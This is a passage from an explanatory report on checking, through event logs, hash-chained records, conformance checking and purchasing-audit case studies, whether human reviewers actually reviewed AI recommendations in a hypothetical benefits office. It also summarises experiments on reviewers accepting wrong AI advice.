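P_conf(σ, M) = Σ P(φ) × conf(φ, M),

where conf(φ, M) is 1 if that order follows the procedure and 0 if it doesn't. In tests, this reduced the average error by 59% compared with earlier methods.

Suppose that in 60 of the office's 1,000 cases, the reviewer opened the file and recorded the decision so close together that the clock times can't establish which came first. Treating both orders as equally likely gives an expected 30 deviations. Assuming the file was opened first whenever the times allow it gives none. If reviewers opened the file first in 98% of the other 940 cases, applying the remaining 2% to the 60 unclear cases gives an estimate of 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 deviations.

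That last figure is probably too favourable. The uncertain cases have the shortest gaps between opening and decision, and reviewers in such a hurry may be more likely than usual to decide first. Nor can any of the 60 claimants use the estimate to find out what happened with their own file. It is cheaper and safer for the office to synchronise all three systems to one time server, record any remaining error, and report cases within that error as undetermined.

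### Cases that touch several objects

A batch approval breaks the join in a different way. A reviewer selects 40 cases and clicks "confirm all", and the case system writes a single row listing 40 claim numbers. An ordinary event log requires each event to belong to exactly one case, so the analyst has to copy the row into 40 traces, each of which then appears to contain a separate decision. Unless the log keeps a batch identifier, it no longer shows that one click settled all 40 cases.

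Process miners call this forcing of events into single cases "flattening". It distorts the data in two ways, which *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) describes as replicating events and interleaving unrelated behaviour. The first is called convergence, where one event appears in several cases, and the second is divergence, where unrelated events of the same kind appear in one case. *An Event Data Extraction Approach from SAP ERP for Process Mining* (2021) gives the example of an order with several items. If the order is the case, the packing events for all the items end up in the same trace.

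Both can happen to a couple who each claim benefits and submit one payslip. Reviewer 12 opens the payslip once and then decides both claims:

| Time | Activity | Linked objects and their roles |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31:07 | Document opened | Payslip 88 (read), claims 0731 and 0732 (evidence for), reviewer 12 (reader) |
| 10:33:40 | Decision recorded | Claim 0731 (decided), recommendation 5510 (followed), reviewer 12 (decider) |
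| 10:34:02 | Decision recorded | Claim 0732 (decided), recommendation 5511 (followed), reviewer 12 (decider) |

If the office treats each claim as a case, it has to copy the opening into both traces. The dwell times of 2 minutes 33 seconds and 2 minutes 55 seconds then add up to almost five and a half minutes, although the reviewer spent less than three. If it treats the household as the case, the trace becomes ⟨R, R, O, D, D, N, N⟩. The trace would be the same if the reviewer had decided claim 0731, corrected that decision, and never decided claim 0732, so nobody could tell from it that the second claimant's review had been skipped.

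An object-centric log avoids this because one event can refer to any number of objects, as in the table. *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main format. Events and objects each have a type, and a qualifier on each link gives the object's role in the event, such as reader or decider. Objects can also be linked to each other, so the log can record that payslip 88 belongs to both claims. Object attributes can change over time, so the office can record that the claimant's income figure was one amount when the reviewer opened the file and another an hour later. The office needs this kind of data to check the constraint that nothing new may enter a case after the review.

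Whether the office needs such a log depends on its work. If each claim has its own file, decision and notice, the ordinary format loses little. Much of the case for object-centric logs comes from people with a stake in them. Van der Aalst, for example, co-wrote the standard and also works for Celonis, which sells software for analysing such logs. But the argument about the couple's payslip doesn't depend on who makes it, and an office that permits batch approvals has the problem from the start.

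### Was a human able to intervene?

A log can contain all the relevant events and still be insufficient to settle a legal question about them. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for when a record can settle a yes-or-no question about specific events. The record needs a typing, which maps each event to the relevant legal category, and the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority over what and when.

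One of Janssen's examples is whether a human was able to intervene, which depends on whether somebody had the authority to stop the decision and enough time to do it. For case 0417, the bare log shows a decision by reviewer 12 at 09:20:41 and a notice at 11:00:00. It doesn't show which event put the refusal into effect, so the time between these entries may not be the time available to stop it. The log also has no record of reviewer 12's powers.

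Giving each event a type would mark the recorded decision as the act of a person overseeing the AI, and some later event as the point of no return. Suppose the mailing system locks its print queue at 09:15 for letters that leave at 11:00. The lock is then the point of no return. The window for intervention ran from 09:02:11 to 09:15:00, less than 13 minutes, and reviewer 12 recorded a decision more than five minutes after it closed. An override would have changed an entry in the case system, but the refusal letter would still have gone out.

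To establish reviewer 12's authority, the log, or a register linked to it, has to show that they had permission to override this kind of refusal, that the permission had begun by the time the window opened, and that nobody had revoked it. A current staff list isn't enough, because it gives today's permissions, not last March's.

Janssen presents the criterion only as a necessary condition, because a record can meet it and still be incomplete or dishonest. It also doesn't cover questions about patterns across many cases, which include most questions about attention. The argument is close to true by definition, since Janssen assumes a bare log without typing or relations and then shows that such a log can't be used to answer questions that depend on them. Janssen concedes that the argument would be trivial if the logs in use already carried both. A planned experiment would give the same cases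 to three expert panels, one with a bare log, one with added links between events, and one with links and legal types. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would fail. Janssen has not yet reported results, so for now the criterion is most useful for finding missing fields before an audit.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, starts from a similar complaint. Logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures that arise between the person and the system, for instance when nobody is sure whose decision it was. Its proposed minimum schema has six kinds of record:

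- transfers of authority, such as the moment a claim passes from the AI to a reviewer;
- the system's declared role compared with its observed role;
- oversight checkpoints;
- repair episodes, in which somebody notices a misunderstanding or error and corrects it;
- grounding signals, which indicate whether person and system are working from the same understanding;
- ownership of the final decision.

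The office's software could start storing transfers, checkpoints and ownership right away, since these are events or facts. The AI's observed role, however, has to be inferred from hundreds of decisions. The office may declare its AI advisory, but a log field for the role it plays in practice would record somebody's conclusion. The paper illustrates the schema with a made-up hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot. Neither example shows how well the schema works when busy reviewers have to produce the records.

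### Hash chains and signatures

The office controls the log that it may later need to defend itself. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that whoever runs the servers can edit an ordinary application log without anyone noticing. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't require a tamper-proof log, but the article argues that a log has no value as evidence if its owner can't rule out undetected changes. This is an overstatement, since an unprotected log gains some support if the mailing company's records agree with it. The article's author is also developing a signing method, so may have an interest in the claim. Still, a claimant has good reason to ask whether the office could have changed the log.

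A hash chain makes later changes visible. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. The chain works as follows:

1. The software computes the hash of the first row, h₁ = H(row 1).
2. For each later row, it hashes the row together with the previous hash, hₙ = H(row n, hₙ₋₁), and stores the result beside the row.
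3. To check the log, an auditor recomputes all the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

If somebody changes the time in row 4 from 11:00 to 12:00, h₄ no longer matches. To hide the change, they have to recompute h₄ and every later hash. An administrator with access to the whole log can do that in seconds, so the chain alone offers no protection from the office itself. The office can solve this by sending the latest hash every evening to an outsider, such as its auditor. If someone then rewrote the log or cut its last hundred rows, it would no longer match the outsider's copy of the hash.

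A digital signature adds evidence of who made the record. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed exactly this content. In Solozobov's schema, the software puts the record into a standard form, signs it, and then computes the chain's hash over the record including the signature. Nobody may edit the record afterwards. If the office learns in May that a refusal from March was wrong, it appends a new record that refers to the old one. The signature gives little protection against an administrator who can edit the log and also holds the key, because that person can sign the edited version. Even an older design that keeps changing its keys protects only the entries made before a break-in. An intruder can still delete entries or add false ones from then on.

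Speed is a problem for systems that make thousands of decisions a second, but not for the benefits office. Solozobov estimates, by extrapolation rather than measurement, that a simple hash chain could handle between 3 and 13 full records a second. If the office recorded four events for each of 1,000 cases a month, it would need about 22 minutes of computing a month at the slowest rate. At 5 to 20 kilobytes per record, the log would grow by 20 to 80 megabytes a month.

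The most detailed recent design using these tools for human review comes from software development. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe a system by their employer, the software company JFrog, for code written by AI agents. A program outside the agent's control records each session, including the prompts, the agent's replies and the tools it used. When someone commits the finished change to the project, the program computes a digest of every session log and signs a statement that links the digests to the change. The statement also names the models, an accountable owner and any human reviewers. Before the change goes live, a checkpoint verifies the signature and the digests, and blocks the change if anything is missing.

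The blocking is the part most worth copying. The benefits office could have its mailing system hold back every refusal that lacks a signed record that someone opened the file and made a decision. This would prevent some skipped reviews instead of finding them a month later. Depending on how the block is set up, though, it can still let skipped steps through. Kainan and Hershman warn that on GitHub, a widely used code platform, a required check with the status "skipped" counts as passed.

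The design is weaker at recording the review itself. Its statement has a field for the reviewers' names but no standard field for when they looked at the change or what they read, so the entry is an attestation that is well protected against later edits. In the example of a developer working alongside an agent, the same person appears as owner and reviewer. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that the signed claims are true. They describe the system's components but don't report results from using it.

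### The reviewers' privacy

A log detailed enough to test reviews is also a minute-by-minute record of somebody's working day. A manager could see from the access log alone when reviewer 12 starts work, how long lunch lasts and whether the afternoons are slower. Van der Aalst counts staff resistance among the main obstacles to process mining, because process mining makes undesirable behaviour visible, and recommends support from top management and clear communication. Reviewers may have better reasons to object than a lack of communication. If managers use the log to rank staff by cases per hour, reviewers will read less, which will weaken the oversight that the office set out to check.

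The law limits such uses. Account names and times are personal data about the reviewers, so under the GDPR the office has to state why it collects them, collect only what that purpose requires, and delete them when it no longer needs them. Many countries add rules for the workplace. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in introducing technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights said that when an employer monitors staff, national courts should consider, among other things, whether the staff had advance notice and whether less intrusive methods were available. The office therefore has reason not to collect keystrokes, screen recordings or webcam footage, since none of its five constraints requires them.

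Pseudonyms make the records less intrusive and barely weaken the tests. Solozobov's schema uses them by default for anyone who overrides a decision. If all the office's systems use the same code for each person, the office can check whether the same person opened and decided a case. It can keep the list of authorised reviewers under the same codes. Only someone with the key to the codes, perhaps the data-protection officer, needs to connect "reviewer 12" to a name, and only when a deviation needs to be discussed with that reviewer. Pseudonyms give little protection in an office with six reviewers, because anyone with the holiday rota can match a reviewer's absence to a gap in the records.

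Tamper-evidence also conflicts with privacy, because a hash chain exposes deletions and data-protection law sometimes requires them. The office can encrypt the personal details in each record and destroy the key when the details must be deleted, which makes them unreadable but leaves the chain intact. It can also keep the details in a separate file and put only their hash in the chain. A plain hash of a staff number gives little protection, though, because if there are 10,000 possible numbers, a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. The software therefore has to mix in a secret value before hashing. The same applies to income figures and dates of birth. If the chain holds only the hash of a payslip, the office must keep the payslip itself for as long as anyone may want to know what the reviewer could have seen.

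## Testing whether the review step took place

Once the benefits office has joined its logs, it can compare every trace with its written procedure. Suppose that one month's 1,000 refusals, none of which ended an existing payment, fall into three groups:

- 880 cases follow the procedure, ⟨R, O, D, N⟩.
- In 70 cases nobody opened the file, ⟨R, D, N⟩.
- In 50 cases the reviewer opened the file only after recording the decision, ⟨R, D, O, N⟩.

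In 120 cases, or 12%, the reviewer decided without having opened the file. With only three kinds of trace, a spreadsheet would be enough to find these cases. Real logs can contain more than a hundred kinds, and analysts then use conformance checking. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) lists three approaches: token replay, alignments and rule checking. The choice matters because token replay and alignments give the same trace different scores, and both give this office a high overall score despite these 120 cases.

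### The procedure as a Petri net

Token replay and alignments compare a trace with a model of the whole procedure, usually a Petri net. *Business Process Mining for Internal Fraud Risk Reduction*, a draft by Jans, Lybaert and colleagues about purchasing at a large European financial company, explains how such a net works. Boxes, called transitions, stand for activities, and circles, called places, stand for the states in between. Arrows connect them. A place can hold tokens, and a transition can "fire" only when each place leading into it holds at least one. When it fires, it removes one token from each of those places and puts one into each place that follows.

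The net for the benefits office is a single line, with places in round brackets and transitions in square ones:

(received) → [R] → (to open) → [O] → (to decide) → [D] → (to notify) → [N] → (closed)

A case starts with one token in "received". Issuing the recommendation moves the token to "to open", and only opening the file can move it on to "to decide". The decision can't fire until the token gets there, which is how the net represents the duty to look at the file first.

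A plain list would work as well for four steps in a fixed order. The net becomes useful when a procedure has branches. For example, the office could require checks of the claimant's income and identity, in either order. Opening the file could then put a token in each of two places, and the decision would need both checks to be complete. The purchasing process in the draft has such a branch, because the goods and invoice can arrive in either order but the company normally needs both before it pays.

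### Token replay

In token replay, software takes the events of a trace in order and fires the matching transitions. If an event occurs when its transition has no token available, the software adds the missing token and carries on. It keeps four counts: tokens produced (p), consumed (c), missing (m) and remaining at the end (r). For one of the 70 cases in which nobody opened the file, the replay goes like this:

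1. The software puts a token in "received", so p = 1.
2. R moves it to "to open". Now c = 1 and p = 2.
3. D needs a token in "to decide", which is empty. The software adds one, so m = 1. D consumes it and puts a token in "to notify", which makes c = 2 and p = 3.
4. N moves that token to "closed", so c = 3 and p = 4. The software then removes it to end the case, and c = 4.
5. The token that R put in "to open" is still there, so r = 1.

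The fitness of the trace, a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the model, is

fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p) = ½(1 − 1/4) + ½(1 − 1/4) = 0.75.

The first half of the formula penalises activities that happened too early, and the second half penalises work left undone. A case that follows the procedure has c = p = 5 with nothing missing or remaining, so it scores 1.

In a case opened late, "to decide" is again empty when D occurs, so the software adds a token. When the reviewer opens the file afterwards, O takes the token from "to open" and puts one in "to decide", where it stays. One token is again missing and one remains, but the trace has an extra event, so c = p = 5 and the fitness is ½(1 − 1/5) + ½(1 − 1/5) = 0.80.

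Token replay is fast, and the location of a missing or leftover token indicates where the case departed from the procedure. But the software repairs each problem as it arises, without looking at the rest of the trace, so in a longer procedure with several branches it may report more faults than are needed to explain what happened.

### Alignments

An alignment avoids that problem by comparing the whole trace with a complete run of the procedure. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes alignments as the state of the art in conformance checking. The software pairs events with steps in what the field calls moves, and *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) distinguishes three kinds:

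- A synchronous move pairs an event with the same step in the model, and costs nothing.
- A log move is an event that the model has no place for at that point. The usual cost is 1.
- A model move is a step that the model requires but the trace lacks. It also usually costs 1.

The software searches for the alignment with the lowest total cost. For a case in which nobody opened the file, it needs a single model move, marked here with a dash in the row for the log:

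| Log | R | – | D | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | R | O | D | N |

The software calculates the fitness score by dividing the cost by the worst possible cost and subtracting the result from 1. In the worst case nothing matches, so every event in the trace is a log move and every step of the model is a model move. The trace has three events and the model has four steps, so the worst possible cost is 7. The actual cost is 1, so the fitness is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857.

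A late opening costs 2, because the software counts the opening as missing before the decision and as superfluous after it:

| Log | R | – | D | O | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | R | O | D | – | N |

The fitness is 1 − 2/(4 + 4) = 0.75. Another alignment of the same trace is equally cheap. It treats the opening as correct and the decision as the step in the wrong place:

| Log | R | D | O | – | N |
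|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | R | – | O | D | N |

The software's tie-breaking rule may determine which of the two it returns. If it returns the first for all 50 late cases, a monthly summary would list 120 missing openings. If it returns the second, the summary would list 70 missing openings and 50 missing decisions, although every case in the log has a decision. An analyst should therefore read a few of the traces behind such a summary before reporting it.

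Ties and near-ties also occur when a procedure allows several routes, and the closest alignment may follow one that staff rarely take. *Stochastic Alignments* (2025) proposes a method that also accounts for how likely each route is, and tests it on a travel permit approval process. The method wouldn't help the benefits office, whose model has only one route.

The office chooses the costs, and raising the cost of a missing opening can make late openings score better. Suppose the office decides that a missing opening is ten times as serious as any other fault, and raises the cost of that model move to 10. A case that nobody opened now scores 1 − 10/(3 + 13) = 0.375, which seems fitting. But for the late openings, the software now selects the alignment that moves the decision, because that still costs only 2, and their fitness rises from 0.75 to 1 − 2/(4 + 13) = 0.88.

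### Rules in place of a complete model

A declarative rule, such as "no decision before the file is opened", states one thing that must or must not happen and allows everything else. To check this rule, software reads each trace from the start and reports a violation if a decision (D) comes before any opening (O). In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, the rule is written (¬D) W O, which means that no decision occurs until the file is opened, and none ever occurs if it is never opened. Of the 1,000 cases, 120 violate the rule.

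A rule like this can also hold when no person was involved. If the AI's recommendation went straight to the mailing system, the trace would be ⟨R, N⟩. The software would report no violation, because the trace contains no decision that could have come before an opening. The office needs a second rule, "no notice before a decision", to catch such cases. Analysts who write rules separately have to look for gaps between them, whereas a complete model rejects ⟨R, N⟩ even if nobody anticipated it.

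The main advantage of rules is that they can cover more than the order of events. In a 2024 workshop paper, *End-to-end, no-code business process compliance framework for the banking industry*, Adams, Augusto and colleagues sort controls into four types that users can combine, covering order, person, time and data. One of their examples requires a credit check before a loan offer and requires different people to handle the two. The office's Petri net covers only order, so a case that one reviewer opened and another decided scores 1 by both token replay and alignment.

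All five of the office's constraints can become rules of this kind. The most complicated is the rule for refusals that end an existing payment, where two reviewers must differ. With A for the set of authorised people, the case must contain two decisions, D₁ and D₂, such that

- both came before the notice: t(D₁) < t(N) and t(D₂) < t(N);
- different people made them: p(D₁) ≠ p(D₂), with both in A;
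- each of those people opened the file first: for i = 1 and 2 there is an opening Oᵢ with p(Oᵢ) = p(Dᵢ) and t(R) < t(Oᵢ) < t(Dᵢ).

This version can still miss an incomplete review. For example, reviewer 12 refuses a claim on Monday, a new payslip arrives on Tuesday, and reviewer 7 opens the file and refuses on Wednesday. Two different people have decided, but only one of them has seen the payslip. Jans and colleagues faced a similar problem with purchase orders that staff changed after approval. They concluded that they had to check approvals in pairs, and that the two following the latest change must come from different people. Someone who gave the second approval before the change may give the first one after it. For the benefits office, two different reviewers would have to open the file after the last new document arrived.

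### A fitness of 0.9775 and 120 cases without a prior review

The table puts the results for the month together:

| Trace | Cases | Token replay | Alignment | File opened before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨R, O, D, N⟩ | 880 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| ⟨R, D, N⟩ | 70 | 0.75 | 0.857 | No |
| ⟨R, D, O, N⟩ | 50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | No |
| Mean or total | 1,000 | 0.9725 | 0.9775 | No in 120 cases |

Reviewers decided 12% of the cases without opening the file, yet the mean alignment fitness is (880 × 1 + 70 × 0.857 + 50 × 0.75) / 1,000 = 0.9775. A manager who reads "97.75% conformance" in a report will probably think that reviewers missed only about 2% of the cases.

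The score is so high because it also counts the two steps that software performs in every case, issuing the recommendation and sending the notice. The mean alignment fitness would still have been 0.857 if nobody in the office had opened a file all month, so a score of 0.86 does not show that the office reviewed anything. A trace with no human decision either, ⟨R, N⟩, would still score 1 − 2/(2 + 4) = 0.67.

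Logging more automatic steps makes this worse. Suppose the office adds six steps to the model, such as "letter printed" and "copy archived", which the software performs in every case. A trace in which the file was never opened now scores 1 − 1/(9 + 10) = 0.947, and one in which it was opened only after the decision scores 1 − 2/(10 + 10) = 0.90. The mean rises to 0.991, although the same 120 files were unopened at the time of the decision.

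The scores don't rank the deviations by seriousness either. Token replay gives the late opening a better score than the missing one, while alignment gives it a worse score because it counts an event in the wrong place twice. For the claimant, a late opening is probably the lesser fault, because the notice had not yet gone out in those 50 cases and the reviewer could still have withdrawn the refusal after looking at the file. Neither score shows whether reviewers ever did so.

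The office should therefore always report the number of violated constraints next to the fitness score. This month's report would show that 120 of 1,000 refusals broke the constraint "file opened by the decision-maker" (70 because nobody opened the file and 50 because it was opened too late), that none broke "decision before notice", and that the mean alignment fitness was 0.9775. Since one case can break several constraints, the report also needs the number of cases with at least one violation. The advantage of rule checks is that their results need no interpretation, since each case either passes or fails. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, an undated working paper, call the check against a set of requirements the "ultimate task for the auditor" for that reason.

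Fitness is still useful for detecting changes that no rule covers, such as a new step in the software. A fall from 0.98 to 0.91 between two months while every rule still holds would indicate such a change.

### Choosing a method

Rules are the natural first choice for checking a written duty such as "a caseworker reviews every refusal". They match the way people state duties, cover the people and data involved as well as the order of steps, and give a count that a claimant's lawyer can follow. But someone must write the rules, and they detect only the problems that person foresaw.

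Alignments are good for finding deviations that no one foresaw, and they work best when the procedure has a clear start, end and set of routes. Adams and colleagues note that conformance checking against a process model can take a long time and tends to concentrate on the order of steps, but neither limitation matters much for 1,000 cases of four events each. Token replay is reasonable for a first pass over a very large log or for seeing where cases get stuck, but an analyst who needs to explain an individual case should use its alignment.

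An office with little time could run the rules monthly and the alignments quarterly. It should derive the model from its written procedure, not from the log. Process-mining software can also "discover" a model from the most frequent traces, which helps show how people really work. But if reviewers skipped the file in 600 of 1,000 cases, skipping would be the discovered model's main route, and the 400 proper reviews might appear as deviations.

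### What auditors have found in purchasing logs

Auditors have tested approval steps in this way for years, mostly in purchasing, where somebody has to approve an order before the company places it. Jans and Eulerich (2022) explain in *Process Mining for Financial Auditing* that external auditors test such controls because they can't trace every transaction back to its origin. If the controls work, the auditors rely on the accounts.

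The working paper by Jans and colleagues reports one such test in numbers. A European financial services firm supplied purchasing data, from which they built a log of 10,000 cases, each a single line of a purchase order. The usual sequence was to create the order, sign it, release it (the final approval), receive the invoice and pay. This exact sequence accounted for 3,066 cases, and eight sequences covered 91% of the log. The rule checks then gave these results:

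- An invoice with the same reference number preceded every payment.
- Two different people signed and released the order in every pair of approvals.
- In 21 cases, the person who released the order also recorded that the goods had arrived.

The 21 cases are 0.21% of the log, but a person with both powers could approve an order and then confirm a delivery that never came. The firm had a rule against combining them but had not set up its software to enforce the rule. Checking only the sequence of events would not have found these cases, since the steps could still have happened in the right sequence.

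The draft with Lybaert apparently uses the same log, since its most frequent sequence also occurs 3,066 times. It describes the 10,000 cases as a random sample from 402,108. If the sample was representative, the full year's data would contain about 840 cases like the 21. The log also shows how untidy an ordinary office process can be, with 161 different sequences, 69 of which occurred only once. A model based on the five most frequent sequences covered 80% of the cases, which reassured the company's own experts. But that figure only measures how common those five sequences are, and the other 20% could include both harmless variants and breaches.

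One table in the draft working paper shows an employee who released orders 1,733 times and signed them 1,512 times, although signing and releasing should be separate. Having both powers is a problem only if someone uses them on the same order, and the paper's check found no such case. In the benefits office, too, counts of how often each employee performed each step can't replace a check of each case.

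*A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014), a later study by three of the same researchers, applied process mining to purchasing data from a leading global bank. It found payments without approval, breaches of the separation of duties, and violations of the bank's own procedures. The bank's internal auditors had examined the same data by conventional methods and had not detected these anomalies. *Process Mining of event logs* (Chiu and Jans, 2019) ran comparable checks on a large European bank's complete log, and also looked for employees involved in several violations at once and for work done at weekends. In a benefits office, checking for employees with several violations would show whether the 70 unopened files belong to one reviewer or to twenty.

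Public auditors have also used the method. Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023), a series on the process-mining software company's blog, recounts how City of Vienna auditors examined all 2,550 purchasing cases from 2019 at Wiener Stadtwerke, the city's infrastructure group. Two of the auditors, Handler and Preslmayr (2023), wrote the series. Orders above €20,000 needed approval by two people. Every case followed this rule except one, in which one of the two approvers was not entitled to approve so large a sum. In about 7% of all cases, the invoice came before the order, which suggested that some employees had bought things without authorisation.

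A sample would probably have missed the single exception to the two-person rule. A random sample of 100 of the 2,550 cases would have had about a 4% chance of including it. The auditors used samples only to look more closely at cases in which the full check had found something irregular.

### False deviations

The Vienna auditors also found that nobody had released 17% of the invoiced orders. These orders were all for office supplies, which did not need a release under the rules. If the auditors had not checked this, they would have wrongly reported several hundred missing approvals. They could have avoided these false deviations by including a separate route for office supplies in their model.

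The four-step net would cause the same problem in the benefits office if some refusals ended existing payments. Two reviewers would then open the file and decide, one after the other, so a proper trace would be ⟨R, O, D, O, D, N⟩. The net allows only one opening and one decision, so an alignment counts the second opening and decision as two log moves, and the fitness is 1 − 2/(6 + 4) = 0.80. Refusals reviewed by two people would therefore score lower than refusals whose files nobody opened, which score 0.857.

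Errors in the opposite direction are harder to notice because they produce no deviations to investigate. If somebody adds a shortcut to the model that lets a case move from "to open" to "to notify" when it is decided without being opened, perhaps for "simple" claims, all 70 unopened cases conform. Adams and colleagues point out that conformance checking doesn't test whether the model reflects the requirements. Someone who knows the duty has to compare the model with the requirements, ideally using a few made-up traces that should fail.

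Other false deviations come from the log. The purchasing draft contains three cases in which goods seemed to arrive after an order was signed but before it was released, which the company's software should have prevented. When the researchers looked at the full traces, they found an earlier release in each. The software recorded signatures and releases for the whole order, while the log treated each line of the order as a separate case. The second signature probably belonged to a change in a different line, so all three deviations were most likely false.

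A gap in recording can have a larger effect. Suppose that 40 of the benefits office's 70 unopened files belong to decisions from a single morning, when the document store recorded no openings by anyone. Its access log most likely failed that morning, so the office can't count those 40 reviews as either skipped or performed. It should report that reviewers decided between 8% and 12% of the cases without first opening the file, and that 40 cases are undetermined. The office can find such clusters quickly by plotting deviations by hour, account and software version. A deviation that starts and stops at the same time for all reviewers is more likely to come from a recording fault than from a change in their habits.

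Sometimes an auditor can never establish whether a check took place. Purchasing rules at Wiener Stadtwerke required staff to check every invoice before payment, but the information system did not always contain a record of the check. Handler and Preslmayr concluded that it was unclear whether staff had made the checks. This is the right conclusion for an auditor to draw, and it is still a finding against the organisation, because the organisation can't show that it followed its own rule.

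### Checking afterwards or while the case is open

All the checks so far take place after the office has sent its 120 notices. Adams and colleagues distinguish two earlier times to check. At design time, before any case exists, the office can examine whether its software allows a decision on an unopened file. Conformance checking can't be used then because it needs recorded events. At run time, software can check each case while it is still open.

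Live checks work well for rules that a single event can permanently break. If a decision arrives when the trace is only ⟨R⟩, the reviewer certainly hasn't opened the file, so the software can refuse the decision and ask the reviewer to open the file first. For steps that must still happen, a live check can raise an alarm only when a deadline passes. In the partial trace ⟨R, O⟩, for example, the decision and notice are missing only because the reviewer is still working, yet an ordinary alignment would count them as two deviations (model moves).

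Live checks also need data immediately. If the document store transfers its access log to the other systems overnight, every file looks unopened at 09:20, and a live check would block every decision in the office. A month-end audit avoids this problem and can also account for corrections and late entries.

Once reviewers learn that the "refuse" button is blocked until they open the file, they will open it before every refusal, and the log will record no violations. This protects claimants from refusals on unopened files, but some reviewers may open the file only to enable the button, so a logged opening becomes weaker evidence of review.

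A deployer whose software blocks steps taken out of order should still check afterwards. Jans and colleagues note that an administrator can change the settings that enforce the order, so a setting that is on during the audit may have been off earlier. The monthly check also tests the block. If it finds even one ⟨R, D, N⟩ trace in an office whose software is supposed to reject it, either the block has failed or someone has found a way around it.

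### Applications to AI oversight

The idea of using these methods for AI governance dates back at least to 2021, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and Process Mining*, Pery, Rafiei and colleagues (2021) argued that compliance with such a law would be spread across many departments, outside parties and computer systems, so no one would have a full view of it. Event logs from these systems could show how the work is actually done, where it gets stuck and where it departs from the rules. Pery and colleagues list human oversight among the activities involved but focus on an organisation's compliance work as a whole, including risk management and dealings with regulators. Pery worked for ABBYY, which sells process-mining software.

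Searches of preprints published since 2024 found no study that applies conformance checking to people's reviews of AI recommendations, though deployers or their consultants may run such checks without publishing them. In the nearest published work, *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) uses alignments to score an AI model's reasoning steps against a reference, not to check human reviews. *ComplianceAtlas* has a category for oversight measures that are absent or only partly deployed, but it covers the organisation's arrangements rather than whether a review took place in each case.

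*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) comes closer. It proposes live checks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Before an agent acts, software compares the proposed action with the policies in force and may refer it to a person. The log then records the person's approval or rejection and the policy version, which a later conformance check would need. The paper also warns that sending every action to a human reviewer would comply with the wording of the AI Act's oversight article but defeat its purpose.

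*From Event Logs to Governed Action*, a research agenda by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), proposes that AI agents use event logs to decide whether they should act, ask for approval or refuse. It cautions that logs are partial records shaped by software settings, incentives and staff workarounds, and that an event with the same name may be routine in one organisation and a violation in another. This caution applies equally to audits of reviewers.

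The calculations are no harder for AI, because a refusal that needs a reviewer's decision has the same structure as an order that needs a manager's release. The purchasing audits show that the checks work on tens of thousands of events. The data from AI systems, however, is untested. Purchasing software has recorded who approved what for decades because money depends on it, while many AI systems record the recommendation but not the reviewer. Until somebody publishes an audit of a real review queue, there is no way to know what share of its deviations would have an innocent explanation, as the unreleased office supplies in Vienna did.

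## How often reviewers accept a wrong AI recommendation

In 880 of the benefits office's 1,000 cases, the reviewer opened the file before deciding, but may still have accepted a wrong recommendation. The office can't tell from its log how often this happens, because it doesn't know which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters usually choose the wrong recommendations themselves, so they can measure the catch rate, the share of wrong AI recommendations that reviewers correct.

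### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The paper calls the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The instructions gave the system's accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that they got steadily worse. The system was correct on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the screen also displayed a different recording from the one playing, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

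Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. The answers people gave before seeing a recommendation did not get significantly worse, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall. Every recommendation in the last ten was wrong, so participants corrected 58% of them and accepted the other 42%. Anyone who noticed this could have scored 100% by reversing each recommendation. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without being asked that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when researchers asked directly about changes.

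Participants lost confidence in their own classifications before they lost trust in the AI, even though their unaided accuracy held steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to question their own judgement first.

The paper gives two definitions of successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. In the first ten recordings, participants scored below the AI's 90%. In the other thirty, they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided. A deployer could therefore truthfully report that its reviewers improve on the AI's recommendations, even if the reviewers would make fewer mistakes without the AI.

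### What the percentages are percentages of

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

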